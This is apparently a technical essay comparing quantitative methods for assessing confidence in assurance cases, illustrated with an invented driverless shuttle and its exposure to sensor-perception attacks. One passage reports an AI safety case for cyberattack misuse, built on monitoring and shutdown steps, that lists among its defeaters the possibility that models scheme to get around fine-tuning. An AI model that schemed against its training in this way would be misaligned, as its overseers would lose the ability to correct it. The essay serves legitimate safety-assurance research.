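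Rushby accepts that people can list all the components of a system but cannot be sure they have listed all the hazards or threats it faces. He therefore includes in the argument an explicit claim that the list of hazards is complete, so that assessors can weigh the doubt about it. Developers support this claim with evidence about the method they used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked before. He insists that this is not a trick, because a looser argument would rely on the same assumption without requiring anyone to defend it.

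He is right that an explicit claim is better than a hidden one, but the evidence he has in mind is much stronger for accidents than for attacks. Aircraft engineers have decades of records on which hazards their analyses missed, whereas a list of attacks goes out of date because people are working to find new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody can know that even a list of ordinary hazards is complete, so the argument in effect establishes only that its authors know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

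An assessor can test C against the criterion by asking whether she would be surprised if a researcher demonstrated a new attack on the shuttle next year for less than €10,000. If it wouldn't surprise her, she can already imagine the information that would change her verdict, so her belief in C is not indefeasible, however good the present evidence is.

The maker could respond by adding a claim that the operator will learn of new attack methods and withdraw the shuttles before many people can use those methods. This is better than limiting C to methods known on the day of approval, which would protect the argument but do little for the passengers. With the added claim, news of an attack would no longer overturn the case, because the case would already include a plan for it. The plan still fails if the operator learns of a method only after it has harmed someone.

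Assurance usually requires a space of possibilities that engineers can know and enumerate. Rushby says self-driving cars challenge this basis because their machine-learned software is opaque and their surroundings are unpredictable. But he believes engineers can maintain it by gathering and evaluating some of the evidence while the system is running.

### Four grades of residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby grade each remaining doubt by its risk, which combines the likelihood that people were wrong to dismiss it with the worst that could follow. The shuttle examples in this table are invented.

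| Grade | Meaning | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt is above the threshold for concern | The attack catalogue may omit a workable attack |
| Minor | One such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | An engineer scored an unclear trial by eye |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in both number and combined severity | Engineers scored 10 unclear trials by eye, not 100 |
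| Negligible | Even many similar doubts together are below the threshold | Some test reports have formatting errors |

Only negligible doubts and minor ones that are manageable as a group may remain at the final assessment. A significant doubt doesn't count as residual, and developers have to eliminate it or reduce its risk.

That is a problem for the possible gap in the catalogue, because its worst consequence is a death and nobody knows how likely the gap is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had the same difficulty when they applied Assurance 2.0 to the risk of people misusing an advanced AI system for cyberattacks. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has invented, so the safety case relied on monitoring after release. But monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, and to accept that doubt as residual, assessors would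 have to estimate the risk from attacks they could not foresee. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience. For the shuttle, a lower top speed would reduce the harm from many attacks, including some that nobody has thought of.

An authority might be tempted to call the gap minor, because otherwise no maker could get a case like this approved. The four grades don't prevent that, but they do require somebody to put the judgment in writing, with reasons that others can dispute.

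Assessors can ignore residual doubts in the calculation, on the grounds that the grading has shown them to be harmless, or give them a probability. The longer 2024 report derives a limit for the second option:

P(C is false) ≤ deductiveness doubts + evidential doubts + interior doubts

Deductiveness doubts concern possible gaps in the reasoning, evidential doubts concern the evidence, and interior doubts concern steps that are valid in form but may not apply to the system in question. If the assessor puts the chance of a gap in the catalogue at 10 percent, the upper limit on her total doubt is at least 10 percent, however small the other terms are.

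### From subclaims to a number

Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of harm both from avoiding numbers and from trusting them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look small.

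Rushby suggests that one way to understand a confidence of 0.9 is that if assessors approved ten systems by the same process, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure. He admits that nobody can demonstrate this directly and recommends relying on methods with a good record. Perception security has no record comparable to the one he cites from civil aviation, where no aircraft has suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software assured to the highest level of the industry's guidelines.

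Until 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby calculated confidence in a claim by multiplying the confidence in its subclaims or, more cautiously, by adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend either as a default. Multiplication lowers the result as the argument grows. Ten subclaims at 95 percent give 60 percent, and twenty give 36 percent. The result also depends only on the figures at the bottom of the argument, not on how the argument connects them, so deleting a whole branch and its evidence raises the result.

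Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the problem to a difference between logic and probability. Logic requires every subclaim to be true, whatever its purpose. But developers may use several subclaims either to divide a claim into parts or to support the same claim in different ways, and in the second case an extra subclaim ought to raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report therefore has a formula for each kind of step. In their example, three subclaims have confidences c1 = 0.9, c2 = 0.85 and c3 = 0.8, with corresponding doubts d1, d2 and d3.

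| Method | Formula | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d1 + d2 + d3), or 0 if that is negative | The claim needs every subclaim; any dependence between them is allowed | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | c1 × c2 × c3 | The claim needs every subclaim, and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | c1 × P(c2 given c1) × P(c3 given c1 and c2) | Each subclaim builds on the ones before it | 0.761 |
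| Average | (c1 + c2 + c3) / 3 | The subclaims cover separate, equally important parts | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | w1c1 + w2c2 + w3c3 | The subclaims cover separate parts with weights w1, w2 and w3, which add up to 1 | 0.865 |
| Maximum | the largest of c1, c2 and c3 | The subclaims overlap completely | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | 1 − d1 × d2 × d3 | The subclaims support the same claim in diverse ways, and their doubts are independent | 0.997 |

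The chain uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95, and the weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (The expression printed in the report attaches the last two weights to the wrong subclaims, which would give 0.86.)

The same three figures therefore justify anything from 0.55 to 0.997. Much of that range comes from the structure of the argument rather than from dependence, as the Fréchet bounds show. These bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, limit the probability of a combination when only the separate probabilities are known:

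max(0, c1 + c2 + c3 − 2) ≤ P(all three are true) ≤ the smallest of the three

the largest of the three ≤ P(at least one is true) ≤ min(1, c1 + c2 + c3)

If the claim needs all three subclaims, the result lies between 0.55 and 0.8, however the subclaims depend on each other. If any one of them is enough, it lies between 0.9 and 1. An assessor who chooses the wrong kind of formula can make a bigger mistake than one who misjudges the dependence.

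The weighted average needs particular care in security, because an attacker who can choose will not spread attempts according to the assessor's weights. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the average with a system that faces two hazards. They assign 60 percent of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30 percent to the second alone and 10 percent to everything else, with confidences of 90, 95 and 80 percent. The average is 90.5 percent, and 99 percent confidence that the division is complete reduces it to 89.6 percent. This makes sense if chance decides which hazard the system meets. If the three parts were instead three kinds of attack, and the claim, like C, was that no attack of any kind works, the claim could be no more probable than its weakest part, which is 80 percent.

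### The shuttle's four legs

Suppose the maker has dealt with the open defeaters and the assessor goes on to the calculation. Each of the four legs is still at 82.6 percent. Each leg bears on the whole of C, so the relevant formulas are the product of doubts and the maximum. The product of doubts gives 99.9 percent, as NoisyOR did, because the two calculations match when every link strength is 1 and there is no leakage. The maximum gives 82.6 percent, so the other three legs add nothing to the first.

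The 99.9 percent leaves less than half as much doubt as the 99.8 percent from the simple Bayesian network, which also assumed independence. Each leg's 82.6 percent includes the assessor's 50 percent confidence from before she saw any evidence, so multiplying the doubts counts that starting confidence four times. Four worthless items, each of which left her at 50 percent, would give 94 percent by the same formula. Bloomfield and Rushby's check on the weight of evidence should screen out worthless items, but it doesn't remove the repeated counting from useful ones.

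Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the product of doubts is accurate only if the legs are independent, and that the error can be larger when the legs are weak. For two legs at 49 percent confidence, it gives 74 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49 percent, if the legs rule out the same concerns, to 98 percent, if they rule out entirely different ones. They see no practical use for legs that overlap completely, but they include the maximum of the legs' confidences as a cautious limit for assessors who can't justify independence. They recommend trying several formulas to see whether the choice matters.

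The shuttle's four legs all depend on the same catalogue, so 82.6 percent is easier to defend than 99.9 percent. But taking the maximum accounts only for overlap between the legs. It still assumes that 82.6 percent is right for each leg on its own, and a gap in the catalogue would cast doubt on that too.

### How much independence is worth

In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, the argument includes an explicit sideclaim that its legs are diverse and independent enough. Assessors multiply the combined result by their confidence in that sideclaim.

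In one Assurance 2.0 example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. They are 95 percent confident of this from testing and 90 percent confident from static analysis, which examines code without running it. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so their combined confidence is 99.5 percent. If they are 90 percent confident in the sideclaim, their overall confidence is 0.995 × 0.9, or about 89.5 percent.

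Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. Here it lowers overall confidence to 89.5 percent, which is below the figure for either leg alone. The engineers could raise their confidence to 95 percent by dropping the static analysis. By this formula, adding it helps only if they are more than about 95.5 percent confident in the sideclaim.

This happens because multiplication gives the claim no credit if the sideclaim is false. That is reasonable for a sideclaim such as "the engineers tested the software that is now in use", because the results would otherwise be weak evidence about the software in use. But if testing and static analysis turn out to overlap, the tests still provide as much evidence as they did before.

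A mixture avoids this problem by falling back on the maximum if independence fails. With s as the confidence in independence,

confidence = s × (result by product of doubts) + (1 − s) × (maximum)

Neither this formula nor the figures derived from it appear in Bloomfield and Rushby's report. For the two legs in their example, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 percent. For the shuttle, the two approaches compare as follows.

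| Confidence that the four legs are independent | Multiplying by the sideclaim | Falling back on the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 84.3% |
| 0% | 0.0% | 82.6% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same kind of reasoning elsewhere in the report. To estimate a system's overall risk, they multiply the risk if the assurance argument is correct by their confidence in the argument, multiply the risk if it is wrong by their doubt, and add the two results. They don't assume that a system with a faulty argument is certain to fail.

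But the mixture can overstate confidence, because it assumes that each leg keeps its own confidence when independence fails. Whether that holds depends on why independence failed. If the assessor discovered that the four legs shared a serious gap, she might return to her original 50 percent rather than to 82.6 percent. With s at 90 percent, the mixture would then give 94.9 percent instead of 98.2 percent.

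Multiplication is also better justified if the sideclaim covers more than independence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's diagram of the example, the sideclaim concerns whether the two subclaims are enough, and if they are not, the parent claim loses its support. An assessor could therefore split the sideclaim in two, multiplying by her confidence that the legs are sufficient and using the mixture for her confidence that they are independent.

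### A trial on an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried the earlier formulas, the product of confidences and the sum of doubts, on part of their safety case about cyberattacks. They started from a published template for arguing that an AI system is unable to cause serious harm through such attacks. They expanded the claim that if people used the system for a new type of attack, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. This claim rested on three subclaims: monitoring detects new attacks within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and the system goes offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

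The confidences in the three subclaims were 48, 81 and 56 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby describe these as estimates, but Barrett and colleagues made them up for illustration. Each confidence is the product of a figure for the evidence and a figure for a sideclaim, such as 0.6 × 0.8 for detection.

Multiplying the confidences in the three subclaims gives 21.8 percent, the figure Bloomfield and Rushby report. Barrett and colleagues get 17 percent because they also multiply by 80 percent confidence in a sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay. The doubts in the three subclaims add up to 115 percent, so the sum-of-doubts method gives no confidence.

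Bloomfield and Rushby kept the 21.8 percent when they returned to the example with their new formulas. The three steps form a chain, each depending on the success of the one before, and they argue that the definitions of the subclaims already account for this. Barrett and colleagues had worried that the steps were related in other ways, for instance because the same team and budget might support all three. A chain can allow for that, but only if whoever estimates the later figures assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

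Barrett and colleagues also calculated that for this small part of the case to reach 95 percent confidence, each of its seven components, counting the sideclaims, would need about 99.3 percent. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about the future, such as whether executives would switch off their own product. A different formula would not help, because the claim depends on every step.

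The same arithmetic would apply if the shuttle's maker added a plan for responding to new attacks to its case. The operator would have to hear of the attack, confirm that it works on the shuttle and withdraw the fleet in time. Even if each step had a 90 percent chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded, the plan would have only a 73 percent chance of working.

The numbers were more useful for deciding what to work on next. One defeater was that attacks sometimes go unnoticed for weeks, and another was that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With further made-up figures, refuting the first would raise the total from 17 to 25 percent and refuting the second only to 20 percent, so other things being equal, the developer should look into detection first.

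In a separate experiment, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, assigned 40 different expert roles, estimate how likely the template's defeaters were to be true. The copies answered in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the answers after each one. This imitates the Delphi method, in which human experts revise their estimates after seeing those of others. The estimates were between 62 and 73 percent for seven of the eight defeaters, and 19 percent for the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

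Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because human estimates vary so much. They had also tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions and found it better calibrated than the human forecasts they compared it with. But 50 copies of one model have the same training whatever roles they play, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

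## Dempster-Shafer theory, Certus and tests of the quantitative methods

A single probability can't show whether an assessor has mixed evidence or none. She might give C a probability of 50 percent because strong evidence for it balances strong evidence against it, or because she knows nothing about the shuttle. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes these two cases by letting her leave part of her belief unassigned.

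### Mass, belief and plausibility

The assessor divides a total of 1 among the possible answers, including vague ones. Each share is called a mass. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with noisy sensors that detect whether a signal light is red, yellow or green. The readings might justify a mass of 0.5 on red, 0.2 on "red or yellow" and 0.3 on "any of the three".

The belief in an answer is the mass on that answer plus the mass on any more specific answer it includes. Belief in red is therefore 0.5, and belief in "red or yellow" is 0.7. The plausibility of an answer is 1 minus the belief in its opposite, so the plausibility of green is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The readings don't support green, but they don't rule it out.

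C is either true or false, so the assessor needs only three masses, with "either" standing for the part she leaves unassigned:

m(C) + m(not-C) + m(either) = 1

belief in C = m(C)

plausibility of C = 1 − m(not-C) = m(C) + m(either)

| What the assessor knows | m(C) | m(not-C) | m(either) | Belief in C | Plausibility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong evidence on both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
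| Strong evidence of a weakness | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Belief in C is zero both when the assessor knows nothing and when she has strong evidence of a weakness, but the plausibility of C is high in the first case and low in the second. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, point out that she doesn't have to assume how the mass on a vague answer divides among the specific ones. They think this could help engineers who have to rely on expert opinion because they can't measure something precisely. For example, if the assessor doubts that anyone attacked the shuttle during the year its service records cover, she can leave nearly all of the mass from those records on "either".

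### Dempster's rule on two of the shuttle's results

Dempster's rule combines two pieces of evidence. The assessor multiplies each mass from the first piece by each mass from the second and assigns the product to whatever the two answers have in common. If the answers contradict each other, she discards the product. She then scales up the remaining products so they add up to 1.

Suppose she puts a mass of 0.6 on C for the penetration test, puts 0.1 on not-C because the first round found working attacks, and leaves 0.3 unassigned. For the test suite, she puts 0.5 on C and leaves 0.5 unassigned. These masses are invented, like the shuttle's other figures.

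| | Test suite: C (0.5) | Test suite: either (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test: C (0.6) | C: 0.30 | C: 0.30 |
| Penetration test: not-C (0.1) | Contradiction: 0.05 | not-C: 0.05 |
| Penetration test: either (0.3) | C: 0.15 | either: 0.15 |

The products for C add up to 0.75. After she discards the contradiction, 0.95 of the total remains, so belief in C is 0.75 / 0.95, or 78.9 percent. The mass on not-C is 5.3 percent and the unassigned mass is 15.8 percent, which makes the plausibility of C 94.7 percent.

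The rule assumes that the two sources are independent. If the assessor enters the test suite's report twice by mistake, belief in C rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and four copies raise it to 0.94. The unassigned mass, which is meant to record her ignorance, drops from 0.5 to 0.06 although she has learned nothing. Four different reports based on one consultant's catalogue would have a milder version of the same problem.

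Multiplying likelihood ratios goes wrong in the same way, but in a BBN the assessor can draw an arrow between results to show that they are dependent. Dempster's rule has no way to represent this dependence. According to *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Dempster stressed that the real-world meaning of independence is unclear. Mathematicians have proposed other rules for overlapping sources. Under some of them, combining an item with itself changes nothing, so a second copy of the report would leave belief at 0.5. But such a rule gives too little weight to sources that overlap only partly, and the assessor still has to judge how much her sources overlap.

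Discarding contradictions can also hide how serious a disagreement is. Suppose a researcher announces a working attack on the shuttle, and the assessor puts 0.9 on not-C and leaves 0.1 unassigned. When she combines this with the earlier result, 71 percent of the total is contradiction, which she discards. Belief in C falls to 27 percent and the mass on not-C rises to 67 percent. Somebody is probably badly wrong about the shuttle, but these figures look like an ordinary balance of evidence. The assessor ought to find out who is wrong before calculating anything.

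Bloomfield and Rushby see no use for Dempster-Shafer theory in Assurance 2.0. They accept it as a plausible way to evaluate evidence, though they note that other researchers dispute Dempster's rule and have proposed many replacements. They object mainly to using the theory for the reasoning steps above the evidence, where they want ordinary logic.

### Verbal levels and written rules in Certus

An assessor who doubts her numerical estimates can express her confidence in words instead. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) introduced a small programming language in which she states how strongly she believes each claim and writes rules for passing belief up the argument. The 2025 paper has seven levels of belief. The current version has nine: reject, very opposed, opposed, sceptical, uncertain, low, high, very high and certain. "Low" means weak belief that the claim is true, so it ranks above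 "uncertain". Like Dempster-Shafer theory, Certus distinguishes ignorance from disbelief.

Each level corresponds to a fuzzy set of values on a scale from −1 (complete disbelief) to 1 (complete belief), and a value can belong partly to a set. On the *Certus* project page, "high" applies fully from 0.5 to 0.8 and falls to zero at 0.4 and 0.9, while "low" applies fully from 0.2 to 0.5 and falls to zero at 0.1 and 0.6. A value of 0.55 is therefore fully high and half low. This suits how people use such words, since few could say exactly where low confidence ends.

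For the shuttle, the assessor might write these rules, and the program would apply the first one that fits:

1. If belief that the attack catalogue is complete is below "high", C is uncertain.
2. If belief in the penetration test and belief in the test suite are both at least "high", C is high.
3. If only one of them is at least "high", C is low.
4. Otherwise, C is uncertain.

The first rule deals directly with the four items' dependence on one catalogue. The reports can't raise C above "uncertain" while she doubts the catalogue, however good they are. A colleague who disagrees can point to the rule and propose another.

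But nothing in the language prompts her to write that rule. She could instead choose a ready-made function that takes the lowest level, the highest level or a fusion of them all. The project page calls this fusion Dempster-Shafer style, while a 2026 paper by Diemert and Weber describes it as roughly an average. The difference matters because Dempster's rule raises belief when an item of evidence is repeated, and an average does not.

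Certus rules can also refer to live data. For example, the operator could write a rule that lowers belief in C if the shuttle's sensors disagree more often than a set limit. This would keep the judgment up to date after approval, but it would miss an attack that leaves all the sensors in agreement.

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) evaluated the Certus language by analysing how belief moves through arguments of different shapes, how sensitive the results are and how well the rules can express engineers' reasoning. It also included a case study on a medical ventilator. This work can show that Certus behaves sensibly, but not that claims rated "very high" usually turn out to be true.

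### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence, which they collected from fifteen papers. Six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative, five use BBNs and one uses a weighted average. They first tried to reproduce each published example. They then changed some inputs to create a case where the right answer was fairly obvious, keeping the original weights and formulas where they could so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing the method.

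They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three the same way, because two of the papers had no worked example to reproduce, and the example for Hobbs and Lloyd's method, which uses NoisyOR and NoisyAND, was unsuitable for building variants.

In six of the methods, good evidence in one place could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. One of these methods applied a modified Dempster's rule to engine software with four safety requirements. When evidence for all four was strong, 98.8 percent of the mass on the overall claim fell in the "very high confidence" category. Graydon and Holloway then changed the confidence in one requirement to very low, and the figure fell only to 97.3 percent. This would be a serious problem for a claim like C, because an attacker needs only one weakness.

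In three methods, the result also depended on how analysts divided up the hazards. One example had 21 hazards, and the evidence for one of them mostly suggested that engineers had not eliminated it. The method still rated the overall claim 0.765 for sufficiency, compared with 0.801 when that evidence was good. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the other hazards into one, the rating fell to 0.079, although the system and the evidence were the same. Baconian counting has a similar weakness, since splitting a doubt changes the score.

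They also found faults specific to particular methods. One method used a questionnaire about a hazard log, with questions on whether its author and checker were different people and whether there was information on their competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent would get full marks, because any information on competence counted, even if it showed that they were incompetent. Another method had separate nodes for how often a system fails and how severe its failures are, so it could not distinguish a system whose worst failures were very rare from one whose worst failures were common. That difference matters for attacks, because the ones worth carrying out are both easy and harmful.

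The counterexample closest to the shuttle's situation concerns a BBN for the claim that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated its hazards. Graydon and Holloway varied only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (the published example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

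An assessor who was almost certain that the list had gaps would still be 86 percent confident in the system. This is because of a single probability table, which its creators described as "very arbitrary". The table gives the premises at least an 80 percent chance of being adequate even when the list is incomplete, so with 90 percent confidence that engineers had eliminated the listed hazards, the result could never fall below 72 percent. If the shuttle's assessor used this network with the attack catalogue in place of the hazard list, her final figure would barely change even if she distrusted the catalogue completely.

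### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these results arise because the methods calculate confidence in unsound arguments. In Assurance 2.0, assessors would reject such an argument before calculating confidence in it. This reply applies to some of the counterexamples better than to others.

| Counterexample | Bloomfield and Rushby's response | How well it works |
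|---|---|---|
| Strong claims hide a very weak one | Assessors reject the argument as unsound | Well, if they notice the weak claim |
| Favourable evidence outweighs contrary evidence | Developers resolve defeaters first | Well |
| Distrust of the hazard list hardly matters | The argument is unsound, and their own formula is more sensitive | Well |
| Dividing hazards differently changes the result | The example is "contrived" | Only partly |
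| A slightly weaker claim sharply lowers a product | They no longer recommend products as the default | They concede the point |
| Incompetent engineers, or two systems with very different risks | None | They do not discuss these examples |

For the hazard list, they wrongly give the lowest confidence as 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent. This doesn't affect their argument, because nobody would accept a sideclaim as true at either level of confidence. Their formula also multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim, so it gives 76.5 percent for the published example and 0.09 percent for the pessimistic one.

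Bloomfield and Rushby's response about dividing hazards is weaker. They consider two subclaims with confidences of 95 and 50 percent, which average 72.5 percent. Replacing the first with ten subclaims at 95 percent raises the average to 90.9 percent. They answer that smaller subclaims would deserve less confidence, just as a tenth of a test campaign provides less evidence than the whole. That is true if an engineer divides the evidence. But if she divides the claim, each part is at least as probable as the whole, because the whole can't be true unless every part is. The average then rises, as Graydon and Holloway said it would. A better defence is to divide the weight along with the claim. If ten parts at 95 percent share the original weight of one half, the weighted average is still 72.5 percent.

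Checking soundness first also depends on somebody recognising that a claim is too weak to accept. This is easy at 0.1 percent. An assessor who was 70 percent confident in the shuttle's catalogue would find it harder, and Bloomfield and Rushby set no figure below which she must reject the catalogue. If she accepted it, the calculation would go ahead.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, still check the argument but don't use numbers, which they say don't show how much knowledge lies behind them. They rate each claim true, false or uncertain, and allow "true" or "false" only if the evidence is consistent and unambiguous and comes from trusted sources using sound methods. If the justification for a reasoning step isn't rated true, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the rest of the support is.

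Their example is software that looks for cracks in photographs. It did as well as human experts on the same images, but the experts might have found more cracks by inspecting the real surface, so the claim that the software matches human inspection stays uncertain. The claim about the shuttle would also stay uncertain, because nobody can show that the catalogue is complete.

An engineer can treat a doubtful claim as an assumption if there is a reliable way to enforce it, or to detect when it fails and respond. The shuttle's operator might offer monitoring for this purpose, but it would have to detect attacks that the catalogue leaves out. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real cases. They also think nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties, a rule that could keep every driverless vehicle off the road if applied strictly.

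### The effort of putting numbers on an argument

Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that assessing confidence in an argument with about 350 nodes, roughly the size of published ones, would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a BBN and 26 with Dempster-Shafer theory.

The figures come from a model, not from timing people. The model assumes that each judgment about an item of evidence takes five minutes and each decision about a reasoning step takes 30 seconds, times that Diemert and Weber chose by intuition. It also assumes that software supplies sensible default settings for four steps in five. Without defaults, a Certus user who wrote out every possible combination would have to make 10,141 decisions, compared with 971 for the BBN and 1,716 for Dempster-Shafer theory.

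Most of the estimated time is spent assessing the evidence. With 132 items at five minutes each, Certus and the BBN both take 11 hours for the evidence alone. The Dempster-Shafer method requires two judgments per item, one on whether to accept it and one on how firmly, so it takes 22 hours. Its last place therefore comes mainly from the assumption that two judgments take twice as long as one. Diemert developed Certus and, as disclosed in the paper, works for a company that sells assurance software, but Certus's one-hour lead over the BBN is too small to mean much anyway.

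Even 26 hours would be short compared with the 91.9 working days that engineers spent building the argument for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. But five minutes is far too little time to judge how often a vulnerable shuttle would pass the penetration test. The comparison also uses Hobbs and Lloyd's simplified kind of BBN. The estimate leaves out the time a specialist would need to work out which results share a cause, which is the most important part of the job for the shuttle.

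### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who work with such cases. All relied on review by other people, 12 used defeaters and 9 used checklists. Only 2 had applied a quantitative method to a real system, and 13 viewed such methods negatively.

Some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number", some did not trust the results, and the extra work was another important barrier. The first objection seems the strongest for the shuttle, because a figure of 82.6 percent does not show the authority that everything depends on one catalogue, whereas a reviewer could say so in a sentence.

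The interviews are better evidence of what people do than of what works. At least 11 of the 13 critics had never used a quantitative method on a real system. Only 4 of the 19 people had prepared a case that was mainly about security, so the study provides little evidence about how security specialists work. Nobody has shown that review by colleagues, which everyone interviewed used, gives more accurate judgments than the quantitative methods the critics rejected.

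### Checking confidence against what happened later

Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence that the twelve methods worked and found only two studies. In one, Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students judge short arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they repeated the task. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters, and the students may have judged the arguments wrongly. In the other, Nair and colleagues showed their method to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but none had data on whether it did.

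Graydon and Holloway proposed stricter tests. Different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results, and different acceptable arguments for the same system should not lead to very different figures. Most importantly, systems with higher assessed confidence should later have fewer accidents. They recognised that the last test would be difficult because accidents are rare and makers usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

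Nobody appears to have published a study comparing confidence figures from any of these methods with what people later learned about the systems' security.

Even a small study could be informative. For the shuttle, multiplying the four likelihood ratios gave 99.8 percent, and taking the maximum of the four legs gave 82.6 percent. Suppose assessors had recorded such figures for 20 comparable vehicles. If 99.8 percent were right, researchers would probably never find a working attack on any of them within the stated limits. If 82.6 percent were right, three or four would have a weakness on average, and the chance that none did would be about 2 percent. This assumes that the vehicles do not share weaknesses and that somebody eventually finds and reports every attack. Neither assumption is safe, and if attackers kept their methods secret, an overconfident assessor would look accurate.

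## Why evidence about perception attacks tends to miss the same things

Without a record of how accurate earlier confidence figures were, an assessor has to judge from how the evidence was produced whether its errors are likely to coincide. The shuttle's four items of evidence all depend on one consultant's catalogue, even though they look varied, so they could all miss an attack that isn't in it. A shared blind spot is a class of attacks that every item of evidence would miss for the same reason.

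Replacing the catalogue might not be enough, because four new reports could still share a threat model, a simulator, an assumption about how sensors fail, or authors.

### How the four items come to overlap

| Common cause | Penetration test | Test suite | Redundancy analysis | Service records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Limits what the testers try | Limits which attacks go in | Limits which failures the analysts consider | Affects what the shuttles log |
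| Published attacks | Testers start from them | Engineers copy them | Analysts judge from them which failures are plausible | Analysts look for their symptoms |
| Simulator or recorded data | Matters if testers rehearse on it | Many trials may run on it | Matters if analysts use it to check fallbacks | No effect |
| Assumptions about sensors | Testers may attack one sensor at a time | Engineers may do the same | The whole result depends on them | Alarms may need sensors to disagree |
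| People | Same training or briefing | Same choice of attacks | Same idea of what can go wrong | Same idea of what looks suspicious |

The maker's threat model might assume that an outsider who has never seen the shuttle's software could attack only its camera. Published research seems to support this. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025. Attackers without inside knowledge had mostly targeted cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar usually assumed full knowledge of the target.

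With that threat model, the penetration testers would not attack the LiDAR, the suite would contain only camera attacks, and the analysts would consider only the loss of the camera. But researchers have defeated combined camera and LiDAR detectors without inside knowledge, so all three items would contain the same mistake. The service records might miss a little less, since real attackers aren't bound by the maker's threat model, but the operator still has to decide beforehand what the shuttles should log.

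Published attacks are an obvious starting point for a catalogue, but researchers have studied some kinds far more than others. In 41 of the 48 studies, the attack alters the input to a sensor. Only seven studies deal with attacks on sensor fusion, while eight cover a single way of interfering with LiDAR. Khan and colleagues cite only four that coordinate an attack on several sensors. Engineers who build a test suite from this literature will test the popular attacks repeatedly and combined attacks rarely. Penetration testers and the analysts who decide which sensor failures are plausible read the same papers, so their work can miss the same attacks. Monitoring can miss them too. Khan and colleagues found no study of attacks that degrade perception gradually, so an operator who relied on the literature would look for sudden failures.

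Engineers also have few simulators and datasets of recorded drives to choose from. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes three of each. About 20 of the 48 studies used KITTI, a dataset with 14,999 samples from cameras and LiDAR. It has no radar data, so testing on it could not reveal a weakness in the shuttle's radar, however many trials were run. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests.

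According to Khan and colleagues, popular simulators such as CARLA and LGSVL serve mainly to develop driving software and have no built-in way to reproduce physical attacks realistically. To simulate interference with a LiDAR, for example, engineers have to model the laser beam and the sensor's internal processing. If the simulator omits the effect an attack exploits, the suite will miss the attack, and so will penetration testers who rehearse in the same simulator and analysts who use it to confirm that the remaining sensors take over. The service records avoid this problem because they come from real sensors on real roads.

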